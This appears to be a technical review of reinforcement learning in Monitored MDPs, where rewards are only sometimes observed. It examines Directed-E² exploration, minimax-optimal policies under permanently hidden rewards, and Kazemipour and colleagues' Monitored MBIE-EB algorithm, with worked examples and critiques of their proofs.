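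In the same run, the ratio that controls exploration rises and falls irregularly for about the first 8,000 steps, because the agent is still learning its routes and takes a long time to reach some goals. After that, the ratio falls steadily. By the end, only Directed-E² has learned the optimal policy, which is to switch monitoring off at the left end if it is on, and then swim right.

### The agent never stopped exploring

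The experiments used a threshold of 0.01, and the ratio never fell that low. Except during tests, the agent therefore explored throughout every run and never acted on its Q-function.

In Empty with Ask, the agent had to keep exploring. The grid has 36 cells and five moves, and the choice to ask doubles the number of state-action pairs to 360. At 15,000 steps, the agent would need about 960 visits to every pair before it could act greedily, but the average was 42. The required number of visits grows with time, so the agent would have needed about 470,000 steps even if it had visited every pair equally often.

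The experiments therefore show that the agent collected good enough data for its greedy policy to be optimal if exploration were turned off. They don't test the gradual change from exploring to exploiting that Theorem 1 describes.

The total penalty for requests was large, and the test scores leave it out. In Empty with Ask, 7,500 requests at 0.2 each added up to 1,500. An agent that already knew the task would need 11 steps per episode to collect the large coin, so it could earn at most about 1,360 in the same 15,000 steps.

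The other methods reduce their random actions to zero during training, while Directed-E² keeps exploring to the end, so its advantage could come partly from exploring for longer and not only from choosing better goals. The paper doesn't include an agent that acts at random throughout training and learns a greedy policy from the data, which would help to separate the two effects. None of the five ε schedules tested keeps ε above 0.2 until the end. Random actions might do well in small grids like Loop, but they would probably do much worse in the Corridor, because a random walk seldom covers 19 cells within the limit of 200 steps per episode.

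### Effort on pairs that don't matter

Directed-E² treats every state-action pair as equally worth visiting. In the Hazard environment, it returns to the cells that give −10 as often as it can, even after it has learned the penalty.

It also makes many more requests than it needs. Empty has 180 environment state-action pairs with fixed rewards, so 180 answers would be enough to learn them all. The agent made 7,500 requests, or about 42 per reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling suggest that an agent with a model of the monitor could plan which rewards to observe, such as those it has observed least, instead of which pairs to visit.

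A larger monitor makes the waste worse. With four supporters, Empty has 2,880 joint pairs, because the agent counts each action separately for each person who might be present. If its goal is to call the second person while the third is there, it has to reach the right cell and wait for the third person, who has a 1 in 4 chance of being present at each step, even though this call reveals nothing about the environment reward. Kazemipour and colleagues identify this dependence on the number of pairs as a main weakness. Their model-based method did significantly better in 43 of the 48 tasks and about equally well in the other five.

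### Every pair must stay within reach

The guarantee fails if the agent can't reach some pair. That pair's count stays at 0, so the ratio is infinite and the agent searches for the pair forever, never acting greedily.

A pair that becomes unreachable later has the same effect after a delay. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a supervisor leaves for good after the agent has made 10 requests of a certain kind. From about step 22,000, log t is above 10 and the count can't rise to match it. The agent then spends the rest of its time trying to reach the absent supervisor, even if it already knows everything it needs for the task.

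Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling acknowledge that some tasks don't meet their reachability condition and leave these to future work. Restarting the task can help. If the robot gets stuck under a sofa, it can resume its search once someone puts it back in the kitchen. A designer could also remove impossible pairs, but would have to know them in advance.

If the monitor never shows the reward for a state-action pair, the agent can visit the pair but learns nothing about its reward. Directed-E² then relies on the starting value in its reward model.

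### Large and continuous tasks

Each pair needs its own successor function, and each successor function needs an entry for every pair, so with n pairs the agent must store n² entries. Empty with Ask needs 129,600 entries. Empty with four supporters needs about 8.3 million, compared with 2,880 for the Q-function. If the agent updates all successor functions after each step, it makes 2,880 updates per step in the four-supporter case.

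A neural network could replace these tables. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling propose one that takes the current state and the goal state as inputs and estimates the successor value for every combination of action and goal action. The network could use similarities between goals. For example, the agent may reach two neighbouring cells by almost the same route.

Choosing the goal is harder. In a continuous task, the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. Almost every pair therefore has a count of 0, and there is no finite list to search for the lowest count. They suggest storing past experiences and picking goals among those with a low pseudocount, an estimate of how often the agent has been in similar situations. They did not test either idea. Mohammedalamen and Bowling point out that visiting all joint states often enough becomes infeasible in large tasks, which affects any method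 that relies on even coverage.

The agent could reuse its successor functions for new chores, because these functions depend on how the environment and the monitor respond to actions, not on which actions earn rewards. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling mention this as a possible application, but in all their experiments the agent learns from scratch.

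## What should an agent aim for when some rewards can never be seen?

When the monitor never shows a reward, Directed-E² relies on an arbitrary starting value for it. Better exploration wouldn't help, because nothing the agent does makes the reward visible. The agent may then be unable to learn an optimal policy, so it needs a different objective.

### Two worlds that look the same

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that chooses between three actions. RIGHT leads to a snake and UP to gold bars. LEFT leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never observes which. In their grid tasks a snake gives −10, gold bars give 0.1 and a chest gives 1. With these values, there are two possible worlds:

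| Action | What the agent sees | Reward in the chest world | Reward in the snake world |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHT | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| UP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LEFT | ⊥ | 1 | −10 |

Suppose each episode consists of a single choice. The best action is LEFT in the chest world and UP in the snake world.

No algorithm can learn which of these is right. Before the first episode the agent has seen nothing, so it takes LEFT with the same probability in both worlds. Whatever it does, it then sees the same thing in both, so every possible history after one episode has the same probability in both worlds. The agent's next choice depends only on its history and perhaps on some random numbers, so the same holds after any number of episodes.

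Let p be the probability that the agent takes LEFT in a given episode, and assume it otherwise takes UP, since taking RIGHT only adds to the loss. Compared with the best action, the agent loses 0.9(1 − p) on average in the chest world and 10.1p in the snake world. A weighted average of the two losses, with weights of 0.918 and 0.082, is about 0.826 for any p. Over 1,000 episodes, every algorithm therefore has an expected loss of at least 826 in one of the two worlds.

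An agent that always takes LEFT behaves optimally in the chest world. Parisi and colleagues note that every Mon-MDP has such a trivial algorithm, which starts with an optimal policy and never changes it. The impossibility applies to algorithms that must succeed in both worlds.

### Indistinguishable Mon-MDPs

To generalise the example, Parisi and colleagues call two Mon-MDPs M₁ and M₂ indistinguishable if

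P(τ | M₁, π) = P(τ | M₂, π)

for every policy π and every finite history τ. A history contains the joint states, joint actions, proxy rewards and monitor rewards, but not the hidden environment rewards. The set of all Mon-MDPs that are indistinguishable from M is written [M]. The chest world and the snake world belong to the same set, along with every world where LEFT has some other possible reward.

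Parisi and colleagues call M solvable if at least one policy is optimal in every member of [M]. Kazemipour and colleagues call M solvable only if it is the sole member of [M], which requires every environment reward to be observable under some condition. Here, "solvable" and "unsolvable" have this stricter meaning unless the broader one is specified.

The original definition allows the members of [M] to have different monitor functions and doesn't require these to be truthful. An ordinary MDP in which the agent sees every reward is therefore indistinguishable from a task where every reward has the opposite sign and the monitor flips the signs back. The two tasks usually have different optimal policies, so most ordinary MDPs would be unsolvable. Kazemipour and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a truthful monitor and letting the members of [M] differ only in their average environment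 rewards. They also assume that the visible rewards have the same average as all rewards, the condition missing from Proposition 1.

Parisi and colleagues also give a test for unsolvability, but it can fail when two policies tie. By their Lemma 1, M is unsolvable in the broader sense if and only if some member of [M] shares no optimal policy with M. Suppose LEFT really gives 0.1, the same as UP. Both actions are then optimal, so this world shares the optimal policy LEFT with the chest world and UP with the snake world. By the lemma, this world would be solvable, yet no policy is optimal in all three worlds.

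### Planning for the worst case

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the agent should choose the policy with the best worst-case return:

max over π of [ min over M′ in [M] of E(Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ | π, M′) ]

The agent scores each policy by its expected return in the least favourable member of [M], then picks the policy with the highest score, which is called minimax-optimal. In the example, LEFT scores −10 and UP scores 0.1, so the agent takes UP. Parisi and colleagues apply the same idea to a grid where one cell's reward is hidden and the goal gives a visible reward of 1. The agent should walk around that cell to the goal. They acknowledge that the hidden reward might be positive, but the agent still does better than by standing still.

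Kazemipour and colleagues define a single worst-case member, M↓, in which every never-observable reward has the lowest possible value, r_min. Lowering a reward can't increase the return of any policy, so M↓ is the worst world for every policy. Instead of considering a separate worst world for each policy, the agent only has to find an optimal policy for M↓, which is an ordinary planning problem once it has learned the visible rewards and the transitions. If no reward is permanently hidden, M↓ is M itself and the minimax-optimal policy is optimal for M.

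This shortcut works only if all hidden rewards can be at their lowest at the same time. Suppose the agent knows that one of two doors hides a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, while a visible option gives 0.1. If it picks a door at random, it gets 0.5 on average, whichever door hides the 1. But in M↓ both doors hide 0, so the agent would choose the visible option and get only 0.1. The definition used by Kazemipour and colleagues cannot express knowledge that links hidden rewards in this way.

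Kazemipour and colleagues point out that, given unlimited time, an existing algorithm, Directed-E², converges to a minimax-optimal policy if its reward model starts with pessimistic values. If every estimate starts at r_min, the estimates for never-observable rewards stay there while the others converge to the true averages. Their own algorithm also comes with a limit on the number of steps.

### Should the agent assume the worst?

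Two alternatives to the minimax rule are also reasonable. The agent could minimise its largest regret per episode across the possible worlds, or it could assign probabilities to the possible rewards and maximise its expected return. The table applies all three rules to the example, assuming for the last one that the agent gives the chest world a probability of 95%.

| Rule | Probability of LEFT | Average reward, chest world | Average reward, snake world | Largest regret |
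|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case return (minimax) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.082 | 0.17 | −0.73 | 0.83 |
| Highest expected return, 95% chest | 1 | 1 | −10 | 10.1 |

The regret rule sets p so that the regret is equal in the two worlds. Solving 0.9(1 − p) = 10.1p gives p = 0.9/11, or about 0.08. This seems a poor trade-off here, because the largest regret falls only from 0.9 to 0.83, while an agent in the snake world gets −10 in about one episode in twelve.

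The regret rule does better when the possible gain is large. If the chest were worth 1,000, the minimax rule would still choose UP, because it depends only on the worst case, and would give up 999.9 per episode in the chest world. The regret rule would take LEFT 99% of the time, and its largest regret would be about 10. But it also needs an upper bound on the hidden reward, and it is harder to apply in large tasks. The world with the largest regret depends on the policy, so the agent can't replace all the possible worlds with M↓.

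If the chest world has prior probability q, LEFT has an expected reward of q − 10(1 − q), which is above 0.1 only if q is above about 0.918. With a uniform prior over rewards from −10 to 1, LEFT has an expected reward of −4.5, so the agent takes UP.

A prior lets the agent use knowledge that the minimax rule ignores. If the chance of a snake is one in a million, never choosing LEFT is hard to justify. The prior can also reflect why a reward is hidden. If the owner put cameras wherever the robot could do damage, a room without one is probably harmless. But if a room's cameras keep failing because of the heat, the agent has reason to be cautious there.

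However, experience can't correct the prior. Each history has the same probability in both worlds, so Bayes' rule leaves q unchanged however often the agent takes LEFT. When rewards are visible, an agent that wrongly expects a chest corrects its belief after finding the snake once. Here it would keep losing 10.1 in every episode.

The best argument for the minimax rule is safety. Kazemipour and colleagues sum up the agent's attitude in their conference slides as "Better safe than sorry!" The rule needs no probabilities, and if r_min is correct, the agent's expected return is at least as high as the value calculated under the rule. This suits tasks where a hidden mistake could be very harmful. Parisi and colleagues present the rule only as a starting point and note that researchers still disagree about how best to act under uncertainty.

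Existing experiments don't measure how much reward an agent loses by being this cautious. Kazemipour and colleagues test it in a grid called Bottleneck, where every hidden cell actually gives −10, the same as r_min, so the minimax-optimal policy is also the one a fully informed agent would follow. If the hidden cells gave 0 and lay on a shortcut to the chest, the agent would still avoid them, and the test would measure the reward it lost.

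### How low is the lowest reward?

The minimax rule depends heavily on r_min. Suppose the household robot can earn a reward of 1 by reaching the kitchen in five moves, with γ = 0.99. Its third move takes it into a hallway with no sensor, where the true reward is 0. A detour through monitored rooms takes 25 moves. The kitchen is worth 0.96 by the short route and 0.79 by the detour, so the robot uses the hallway only if r_min is above about −0.18.

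When there is no detour and the robot can stay where it is for a reward of 0, it sets out only if r_min is above about −0.98. With an r_min of −10, it never goes to the kitchen, even though the hallway is harmless.

Such a low bound can easily come from an unrelated part of the task. If spilling water in the kitchen gives −10, then r_min is at most −10 for the whole task, and the robot applies it to the hallway too. A designer could avoid this by setting a separate bound for each hidden reward, such as −0.1 for the hallway, but would have to know enough about the hallway to choose that number. The argument for M↓ would still work, since all hidden rewards could still be at their lowest together.

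A bound that is too high is dangerous in a different way. If the designer sets it at −0.1 but crossing the hallway really gives −10, the robot takes the short route in every episode and never sees the damage. The lowest reward the agent has observed isn't a safe substitute for r_min either, because hidden rewards may be lower.

Without a lower bound, a policy's worst-case return is minus infinity if it has any chance of reaching a hidden pair, so the agent must avoid all such pairs. If this is impossible, every policy scores minus infinity and the rule gives no guidance. The regret rule also becomes more cautious as the bound falls. In the example with three actions, if the reward for LEFT could be as low as −1,000, the probability of choosing LEFT falls from 8% to 0.09%.

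### Between solvable and hopeless

In the extreme case, the monitor always returns ⊥. Parisi and colleagues call such a Mon-MDP hopeless, a term from partial monitoring. The agent can learn how the environment and the monitor respond to its actions, but nothing about the environment rewards. They write that it can therefore only maximise the monitor rewards.

The minimax rule leads to the same behaviour if the task never ends, because M↓ then gives r_min at every step and so adds the same amount to the return of every policy (−1,000 when r_min = −10 and γ = 0.99). If the agent can end the episode, though, it may rush to the nearest exit to avoid later penalties when r_min is negative, even if it loses some monitor reward, and it may avoid finishing when r_min is positive.

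Most unsolvable Mon-MDPs are less extreme, and the agent can use the visible rewards to rule out some policies, though not to determine which of the others is best. In the example with three actions, it can learn never to take RIGHT, because UP is better in both worlds.

A hidden reward may also make no difference to the best policy. Suppose the agent can reach a hidden cell only by crossing a snake cell that gives −10. The hidden reward is at most 1, and collecting it ends the episode. The trip isn't worthwhile even in the best case, so the agent can learn an optimal policy without seeing that reward. The same is true if every episode begins with one forced move whose reward is hidden, since this reward adds the same amount to the return of every policy. In both tasks [M] has many members, which makes them unsolvable in the strict sense, but they are solvable in the broader sense because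 one policy is optimal in every member.

In such cases, the minimax rule usually finds an optimal policy, but it can fail when actions tie. If UP visibly gives −10, the lowest possible reward, and LEFT's reward is hidden, LEFT can't be worse and may be much better. But in M↓ both give −10, so both are minimax-optimal and the agent may choose UP. It should break such ties in favour of the action whose reward is hidden.

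### Training with a monitor, then working without one

Parisi and colleagues also consider an agent that trains with a monitor and then works in a place where it never sees a reward. The agent can keep using the reward model it learned during training. If rewards never vary and the agent saw each one at least once in training, it can act optimally afterwards. It can also keep learning about transitions, for example if someone moves the furniture, since it still observes the states.

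When rewards are random, longer training makes mistakes less likely. In the earlier example of a supervisor who leaves for good after ten observations, the agent has a 17% chance of ranking two actions in the wrong order. With 100 observations, the chance falls to about 2%.

The formal definitions don't capture this difficulty. Under them, two tasks with different average rewards count as distinguishable even if training lasts only ten steps, because the tasks produce the training histories with different probabilities. Kazemipour and colleagues write that the agent can eventually identify M if [M] has a single member, but this holds only if the agent can keep returning to conditions where it sees the rewards.

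Training may also miss some situations. For example, a robot trained in a flat may later work in a house with stairs. Under the minimax rule, it would assign r_min to every action on the stairs and stay on the ground floor if it could. The rule does not use similarities between new and familiar situations, whereas Mohammedalamen and Bowling study agents that infer unseen rewards from similar states.

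### Hidden for now, or for ever?

So far, the agent has known which rewards it can never see. If it doesn't know how the monitor works, it has to judge this from a run of ⊥s. Suppose the monitor would show LEFT's reward with probability ρ on each attempt. The chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − ρ)ⁿ

With ρ = 0.05, the chance of 90 failures in a row is about 1%. An agent that knows ρ is either 0 or at least 0.05 can therefore stop after 90 failures with little risk of error. But if ρ could be as low as 0.001, the agent would need about 4,600 failures in a row to reach the same confidence, because at that value the chance of 90 in a row is 91%. If ρ can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of failures is enough.

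The attempts must also take place under the right conditions. If the owner is home only at weekends, a thousand failed requests on weekdays are no evidence about requests on a Saturday. The agent must try every monitor state and action that might reveal the reward, and it can't rule out a condition it has never encountered. If a designer describes the monitor in advance, the agent doesn't need this search, because it already knows which rewards it can observe and how often.

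The search can also lose a lot of reward. In the snake world, 90 attempts at LEFT lose 909 compared with taking UP, plus another 18 if each request carries a penalty of 0.2. The agent sees only the request penalties. The minimax rule therefore makes the agent's final policy cautious, but not the search that leads to it.

The agent can act without being certain whether an unseen reward is observable. It can use r_min for any reward it has not yet seen, keep checking from time to time, and replace r_min with the observed value if the reward appears. If the agent tries every relevant condition infinitely often, it will see every observable reward with probability 1, although it can never be sure that it has seen them all. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm uses some episodes to look for unseen rewards and the rest to act on what the agent has learned.

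## How does a model-based agent decide when to stop looking for a reward?

The algorithm from Kazemipour and colleagues is Monitored Model-Based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus (Monitored MBIE-EB). It is model-based, meaning that the agent estimates the rewards and transition probabilities and plans with these estimates, whereas Directed-E² learns its Q-values directly. Kazemipour's (2025) master's thesis, which has the same title as the joint paper, illustrates the desired behaviour with a robot that waters plants while its owner is away. The robot should water an unfamiliar plant a few times, and the algorithm has to specify how many. If the robot never gets a reward, not even 0, it should assume that the plant is a cactus, which water would harm, and leave it alone.

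### Interval estimation with a bonus

Interval estimation began as a method for bandits. The agent calculates a confidence interval for the average reward of each arm and picks the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. Suppose arm A has given an average reward of 0.6 over 100 tries and arm B 0.5 over 4 tries. If the upper end lies 1/√n above the average after n tries, it is 0.7 for A and 1.0 for B, so the agent tries B.

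In *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, Strehl and Littman (2008) explain why this makes sense. If the chosen arm has a narrow interval, its true average must be close to the best available. If the interval is wide, the arm may turn out to be bad, but the agent learns a lot by trying it.

They extend the idea to tasks with states in two ways. MBIE keeps separate intervals for rewards and transitions, and searches for the most favourable model inside them. MBIE-EB is simpler and adds a single bonus to the estimated reward:

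Q̃(s, a) = R̄(s, a) + β/√N(s, a) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) max Q̃(s′, a′)

R̄ is the average reward the agent has seen for the pair, P̄ is its estimate of the transition probabilities, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The agent solves this equation by value iteration, applying it repeatedly until the values stop changing, and then takes the action with the highest Q̃. Pairs it has never tried start at 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

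Unlike a UCB bonus, this bonus affects decisions made many steps away, because the equation includes it. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 for a state-action pair ten steps away adds about 0.9 to the value of setting off towards it.

Strehl and Littman prove that MBIE-EB acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. They call a state-action pair "known" once the agent has tried it m times, where m is large enough to make the estimates accurate. If the agent's plan keeps to known pairs, the plan is close to optimal. Otherwise the agent is fairly likely to reach an unknown pair, which can't happen too often because each pair becomes known after m tries. The proof assumes that every try provides a sample of the reward, but in a Mon-MDP an agent can try a pair any number of times without observing its reward.

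### Separate bonuses

Kazemipour and colleagues start from the version with three bonuses, one for each unknown quantity:

R̃_basic(s, a) = R̄ᵉ(sᵉ, aᵉ) + βᵉ/√N(sᵉ, aᵉ) + R̄ᵐ(sᵐ, aᵐ) + βᵐ/√N(sᵐ, aᵐ) + β/√N(s, a)

N(sᵉ, aᵉ) counts only the steps on which the agent observed the environment reward. The other two counts include every visit. The last bonus accounts for uncertainty about transitions.

This lets the agent apply what it learns from one joint pair to others. The Empty grid with the Ask monitor has 360 joint pairs, but only 180 environment rewards and two monitor rewards. Once the agent has asked in one cell, it knows the penalty for asking in all the others.

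### The lowest possible reward until one appears

The second change replaces the agent's endless optimism about never-observable rewards with pessimism. If the agent has seen the environment reward at least once, it uses R̃_basic. If it hasn't, it uses

r_min + R̄ᵐ(sᵐ, aᵐ) + βᵐ/√N(sᵐ, aᵐ) + β/√N(s, a)

Kazemipour and colleagues call the result R̃_opt, and an episode in which the agent plans with it is an optimise episode. The same assumption defines a minimax-optimal policy, but here the agent applies it to every reward it has not seen yet, including those it could see if it kept trying. If a treasure chest has an unseen reward of 1 and r_min is −10, the agent avoids the chest and never finds out that the reward is 1.

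### Observe episodes

The third change is a separate kind of episode, the observe episode, in which the agent looks for unseen rewards. It plans with

R̃_obs(s, a) = KL-UCB(N(s, a)) · 1{N(sᵉ, aᵉ) = 0} + β_obs/√N(s, a)

The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the agent has never seen the environment reward and 0 otherwise. The formula contains neither environment nor monitor rewards, so during an observe episode the agent ignores both the −10 it might receive and the penalty for asking.

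The KL-UCB term is an upper bound on the chance that the next try will reveal the reward, given that n tries have revealed nothing. It uses the count for the joint pair, so asking and not asking have separate bounds. If the agent enters a cell ten times without asking, the bound for entering without asking falls, while the bound for entering and asking stays high.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a pair with no successes in n tries, the bound is the largest μ between 0 and 1 that satisfies

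ln(1/(1 − μ)) ≤ β/n

where β is now the scale of the KL-UCB term. Kazemipour and colleagues write that KL-UCB has no closed-form solution and compute it numerically. That is true in general, but with no successes the solution is simply

μ = 1 − exp(−β/n)

If the true probability were equal to the bound μ, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − μ)ⁿ = exp(−β). With β = 3 this is about 5%, so any probability above the bound would produce n failures in a row less than 5% of the time. The table compares this bound with a more general one, √(β/2n), which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1.

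| Tries without a reward | KL-UCB, β = 3 | General bound, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The KL-UCB bound falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the agent loses interest in a hopeless pair much sooner.

Value iteration also lets the agent plan several steps towards a hidden reward. With the Button monitor, entering a cell while monitoring is off doesn't reveal the reward, so the bound for that joint state-action pair shrinks. Entering the same cell with monitoring on is a different pair, and its value stays high if the agent hasn't tried it. This raises the value of pressing the button first.

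### How many episodes of each kind?

Let κ be the number of observe episodes so far. In episode k, the agent observes if κ ≤ κ*(k) and optimises otherwise. It plans at the start of the episode and follows that plan to the end.

The theory uses a constant,

κ*(k) = m₃, with m₃ on the order of |S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵)

where ε is how far below the best return the agent may fall. All the observe episodes then come at the start. For Empty with Ask, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, m₃ is about 10¹⁷ if one ignores constants and logarithms. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore use a different schedule in their experiments:

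κ*(k) = log k, with base 1.005

The paper describes this as a way to mix the two kinds of episode. But with a base so close to 1, log k is about 200 times the natural logarithm of k. It exceeds k until about episode 1,460, so practically every episode up to then is an observe episode. By episode 10,000 the agent has run about 1,850 observe episodes, and after that about one episode in 50 is for observing.

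If each episode lasts 50 steps, the opening block takes 73,000 steps, far more than the 5,000 training steps that Directed-E² had in Empty with all rewards visible. An agent with only 5,000 training steps would spend almost all of them in observe episodes, unless its episodes were very short. This need not hurt its test score, because it updates the values it uses for optimising before every episode, including observe episodes. Each update runs 50 rounds of value iteration instead of solving the model exactly.

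The bonuses in the experiments are also much smaller than in the theory. The KL-UCB scale starts at 0.05 and grows slowly with the number of visits to the state, reaching 3 after about 40,000 visits. At 0.05, a pair whose true probability equals the bound would produce n failures in a row 95% of the time, so the term isn't a useful upper bound. But it still ranks the actions in a state by how often the agent has tried them without success, which is enough to direct the search.

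### An example with three doors

Suppose each episode is a single choice between three doors. Door A gives a reward of 1, door B gives 0.1 and door C gives −10. The agent can ask to see the reward, but each request reduces its return by 0.2. The monitor reveals the reward for half of all requests at A and B, but never at C. The KL-UCB scale is 3 and the other bonuses are negligible. The agent chooses untried options first. It breaks ties in the order A, B, C, and chooses a door without a request before choosing it with one. The schedule is invented to keep the example short.

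| Episode | Type | Choice | Agent sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | observe | A | ⊥ | bound for A without asking is 0.95 |
| 2 | observe | A, asking | ⊥ | bound for A with asking is 0.95 |
| 3 | observe | B | ⊥ | bound for B without asking is 0.95 |
| 4 | observe | B, asking | 0.1 | both terms for B drop to 0 |
| 5 | observe | C | ⊥ | bound for C without asking is 0.95 |
| 6 | observe | C, asking | ⊥ | bound for C with asking is 0.95 |
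| 7 | optimise | B | ⊥ | earns 0.1 |
| 8 | observe | A | ⊥ | bound for A without asking falls to 0.78 |
| 9 | observe | A, asking | 1 | both terms for A drop to 0 |
| 10 | optimise | A | ⊥ | earns 1 |

In episode 7 the agent values A and C at −10 because it has seen neither reward, so B looks best. Without further observe episodes it would choose B forever. After episode 9 it knows that A is worth 1, or 0.8 with a request, so it picks A without a request whenever it optimises.

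In later observe episodes the agent goes back to C, the only door whose reward it hasn't seen, and alternates between asking and not asking. After ten tries of each, both bounds are 0.26, and the agent has lost 200 in hidden penalties and 2 in fees. In its optimise episodes, it avoids C from the start.

If the agent knows the monitor in advance, Kazemipour and colleagues replace the KL-UCB term with the true probability of seeing the reward. That probability is 0 for C, so the agent has much less reason to return to it. The printed formula also leaves out the indicator, so the agent would get credit for seeing the same reward again and again.

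### Are separate bonuses enough in solvable tasks?

The corridor example cast doubt on Kazemipour and colleagues' claim that separate bonuses are enough in solvable Mon-MDPs. In that example, the environment bonus gives the agent no reason to accept the penalty for a request. Their implementation and proof allow a closer test of the claim.

Until the agent first observes the reward, its behavior depends on how the implementation treats counts of 0. The corridor calculation that gave at most about 25 requests applied the bonuses from the start. In the version that Kazemipour and colleagues tested, however, a joint pair gets a fixed optimistic value if any of its three counts is 0, including the count of observed rewards. Collecting an unknown coin then looks equally good with and without a request, whatever the fee. Strehl and Littman let the agent break ties arbitrarily. An agent that breaks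 them at random makes a request half the time and eventually sees the reward, but one that always takes the first action on its list may never make a request.

Once the agent has seen a reward, it takes the fee for asking into account. One sighting is enough for a reward that never varies, but not for a random one. Suppose LEFT gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while RIGHT always gives 0.5. In one run in ten, the first reward the agent sees from LEFT is a 1, so it values LEFT at about 1. It should ask again, but the fee is 0.2, and with the scale of 0.0005 used in the experiments, the remaining bonuses for asking add up to at most about 0.001 and grow far too slowly to make up the difference. From then on, the agent goes LEFT without asking and earns 0.1 on average instead of 0.5.

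The theory uses much larger bonuses. For a given environment action, the agent can then prefer asking to not asking at most

((β + βᵐ) / 0.2)²

times. With γ = 0.99 this comes to tens of millions of requests, plenty to find out which of these two actions is better. But the limit grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Kazemipour and colleagues themselves show that, in a bandit whose rewards appear with probability ρ, the number of tries must grow in proportion to 1/(ρε²). If two actions are close enough in value, the agent stops asking before it can tell them apart. The claim therefore appears to be false when monitoring has a fee, although the theoretical settings fail only at very fine distinctions.

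### What the proof covers

The paper's appendix proves a guarantee for the full algorithm, not for separate bonuses alone. With high probability, the agent's policy is close to minimax-optimal on all but a limited number of steps. The proof divides joint pairs into those that can reveal the environment reward, such as moving and asking, and those that can't, such as moving without asking. The agent must visit the first kind often enough to estimate the environment reward. For the second kind, the proof requires only accurate estimates of the transitions and the monitor reward.

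An agent can know exactly where a move leads and that not asking carries no penalty, but still have a poor estimate of the move's reward. It would need to ask to improve that estimate, and this part of the proof doesn't show that it will.

The agent makes the missing requests during observe episodes, when it ignores fees. The KL-UCB term drops to 0 after the first sighting, but the β_obs/√N(s, a) term remains, with separate values for asking and not asking. The example with LEFT and RIGHT has four joint actions, so the agent goes LEFT and asks in about a quarter of observe episodes. With the experimental schedule, that gives about 365 requests in the first 1,460 episodes, enough to correct an unlucky first sighting if the monitor always answers.

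With the theoretical schedule, the result depends on the observation probability ρ. The observe episodes allow roughly m₁ visits to each joint pair that the agent can easily reach, where m₁ is on the order of |S|/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). The agent therefore sees each reward about ρm₁ times, while the proof requires on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) sightings. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is enough only if ρ is at least 1/|S|. Empty with Ask has 36 joint states, so the threshold is about 0.03, and ρ = 0.05 is high enough. Below the threshold, the agent would have to collect the remaining sightings in optimise episodes, where it takes the fee into account again.

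The guarantee as printed can't hold for every ρ above 0, even for a monitor without fees. The number of observe episodes, m₃, doesn't depend on ρ, so if ρ is extremely small, they may all pass before the agent has seen any reward. Suppose one action gives 1, another gives 0, and r_min is −1. In the optimise episodes, the agent values both actions at −1 and tries them equally often. Half the time, the first reward it sees is the 0. By then it has tried both actions so often that the bonus for the other one is negligible, so it keeps choosing the action that gives 0 and never discovers the 1. However, for the guarantee to fail in this example, ρ would have to be below about 10⁻¹³ when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

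A natural fix would be to lengthen the observing phase in proportion to 1/ρ whenever 1/ρ exceeds |S|. This change would need its own proof. The logarithmic schedule avoids the problem in the long run because the agent never stops observing, but the theorem doesn't cover that schedule. It therefore remains an open question whether the published algorithm has its stated guarantee when monitoring has a fee and ρ is below about 1/|S|.

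### Removing parts of the algorithm

Kazemipour and colleagues also test simpler versions of the algorithm in the Bottleneck grid, where some cells can have permanently hidden rewards of −10.

| Version | All rewards observable, ρ = 1 | Some never observable, ρ = 1 | Some never observable, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate bonuses only | succeeds | fails | not reported |
| bonuses and pessimism | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
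| full algorithm | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

With only separate bonuses, the agent keeps visiting the hidden cells because its optimism about them never declines. Its success in the solvable version doesn't settle the question about fees, because Bottleneck's rewards don't vary, so the agent needs to see each one only once.

An agent that uses pessimism but no observe episodes does well if the monitor always reveals observable rewards under the right conditions, because one try is then enough to tell whether a reward is observable. If the monitor reveals them only 5% of the time, the first try usually fails, and the agent gives up on rewards it could have seen by trying more times. This is the same mistake as choosing door B in episode 7 and never going back to A.

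None of these tests removes the KL-UCB term while keeping the observe episodes, so they don't show how much that term contributes. In the theoretical settings it contributes very little, because with γ = 0.99, β_obs is in the hundreds and the visit bonus is always far larger than the KL-UCB term. In the experiments β_obs is only 0.0005, and the KL-UCB term is larger than the visit bonus for at least the first 10,000 tries of a pair.

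### Two models and a fixed schedule

Kazemipour and colleagues regard the two separate models as a limitation and write that optimising for both aims at once would be "more elegant". They compare their approach to early exploration algorithms for ordinary MDPs, including E³, which also solves two models. Strehl and Littman connect E³'s use of two models with its need to recognise when it has learned the task well enough.

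They also describe deciding when to stop looking as an optimal stopping problem, but their schedule isn't designed to solve it. The number of observe episodes depends only on how many episodes have passed, so it is the same whether the agent has seen every reward or none. The KL-UCB term affects where the agent looks, but not how long it keeps looking. An agent that knew ρ was either 0 or at least 0.05 could stop after 90 unanswered requests, but even after that many, Monitored MBIE-EB would still return to door C in its later observe episodes.

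## Can an agent infer rewards it can never observe?

Monitored MBIE-EB and Directed-E² both keep a separate reward estimate for each pair of environment state and action, so they can't use one observed reward to estimate another. An agent can generalize between states if it predicts rewards from their features, such as plant type. After seeing the reward for watering ferns in one room, it can expect a similar reward for watering the ferns next door.

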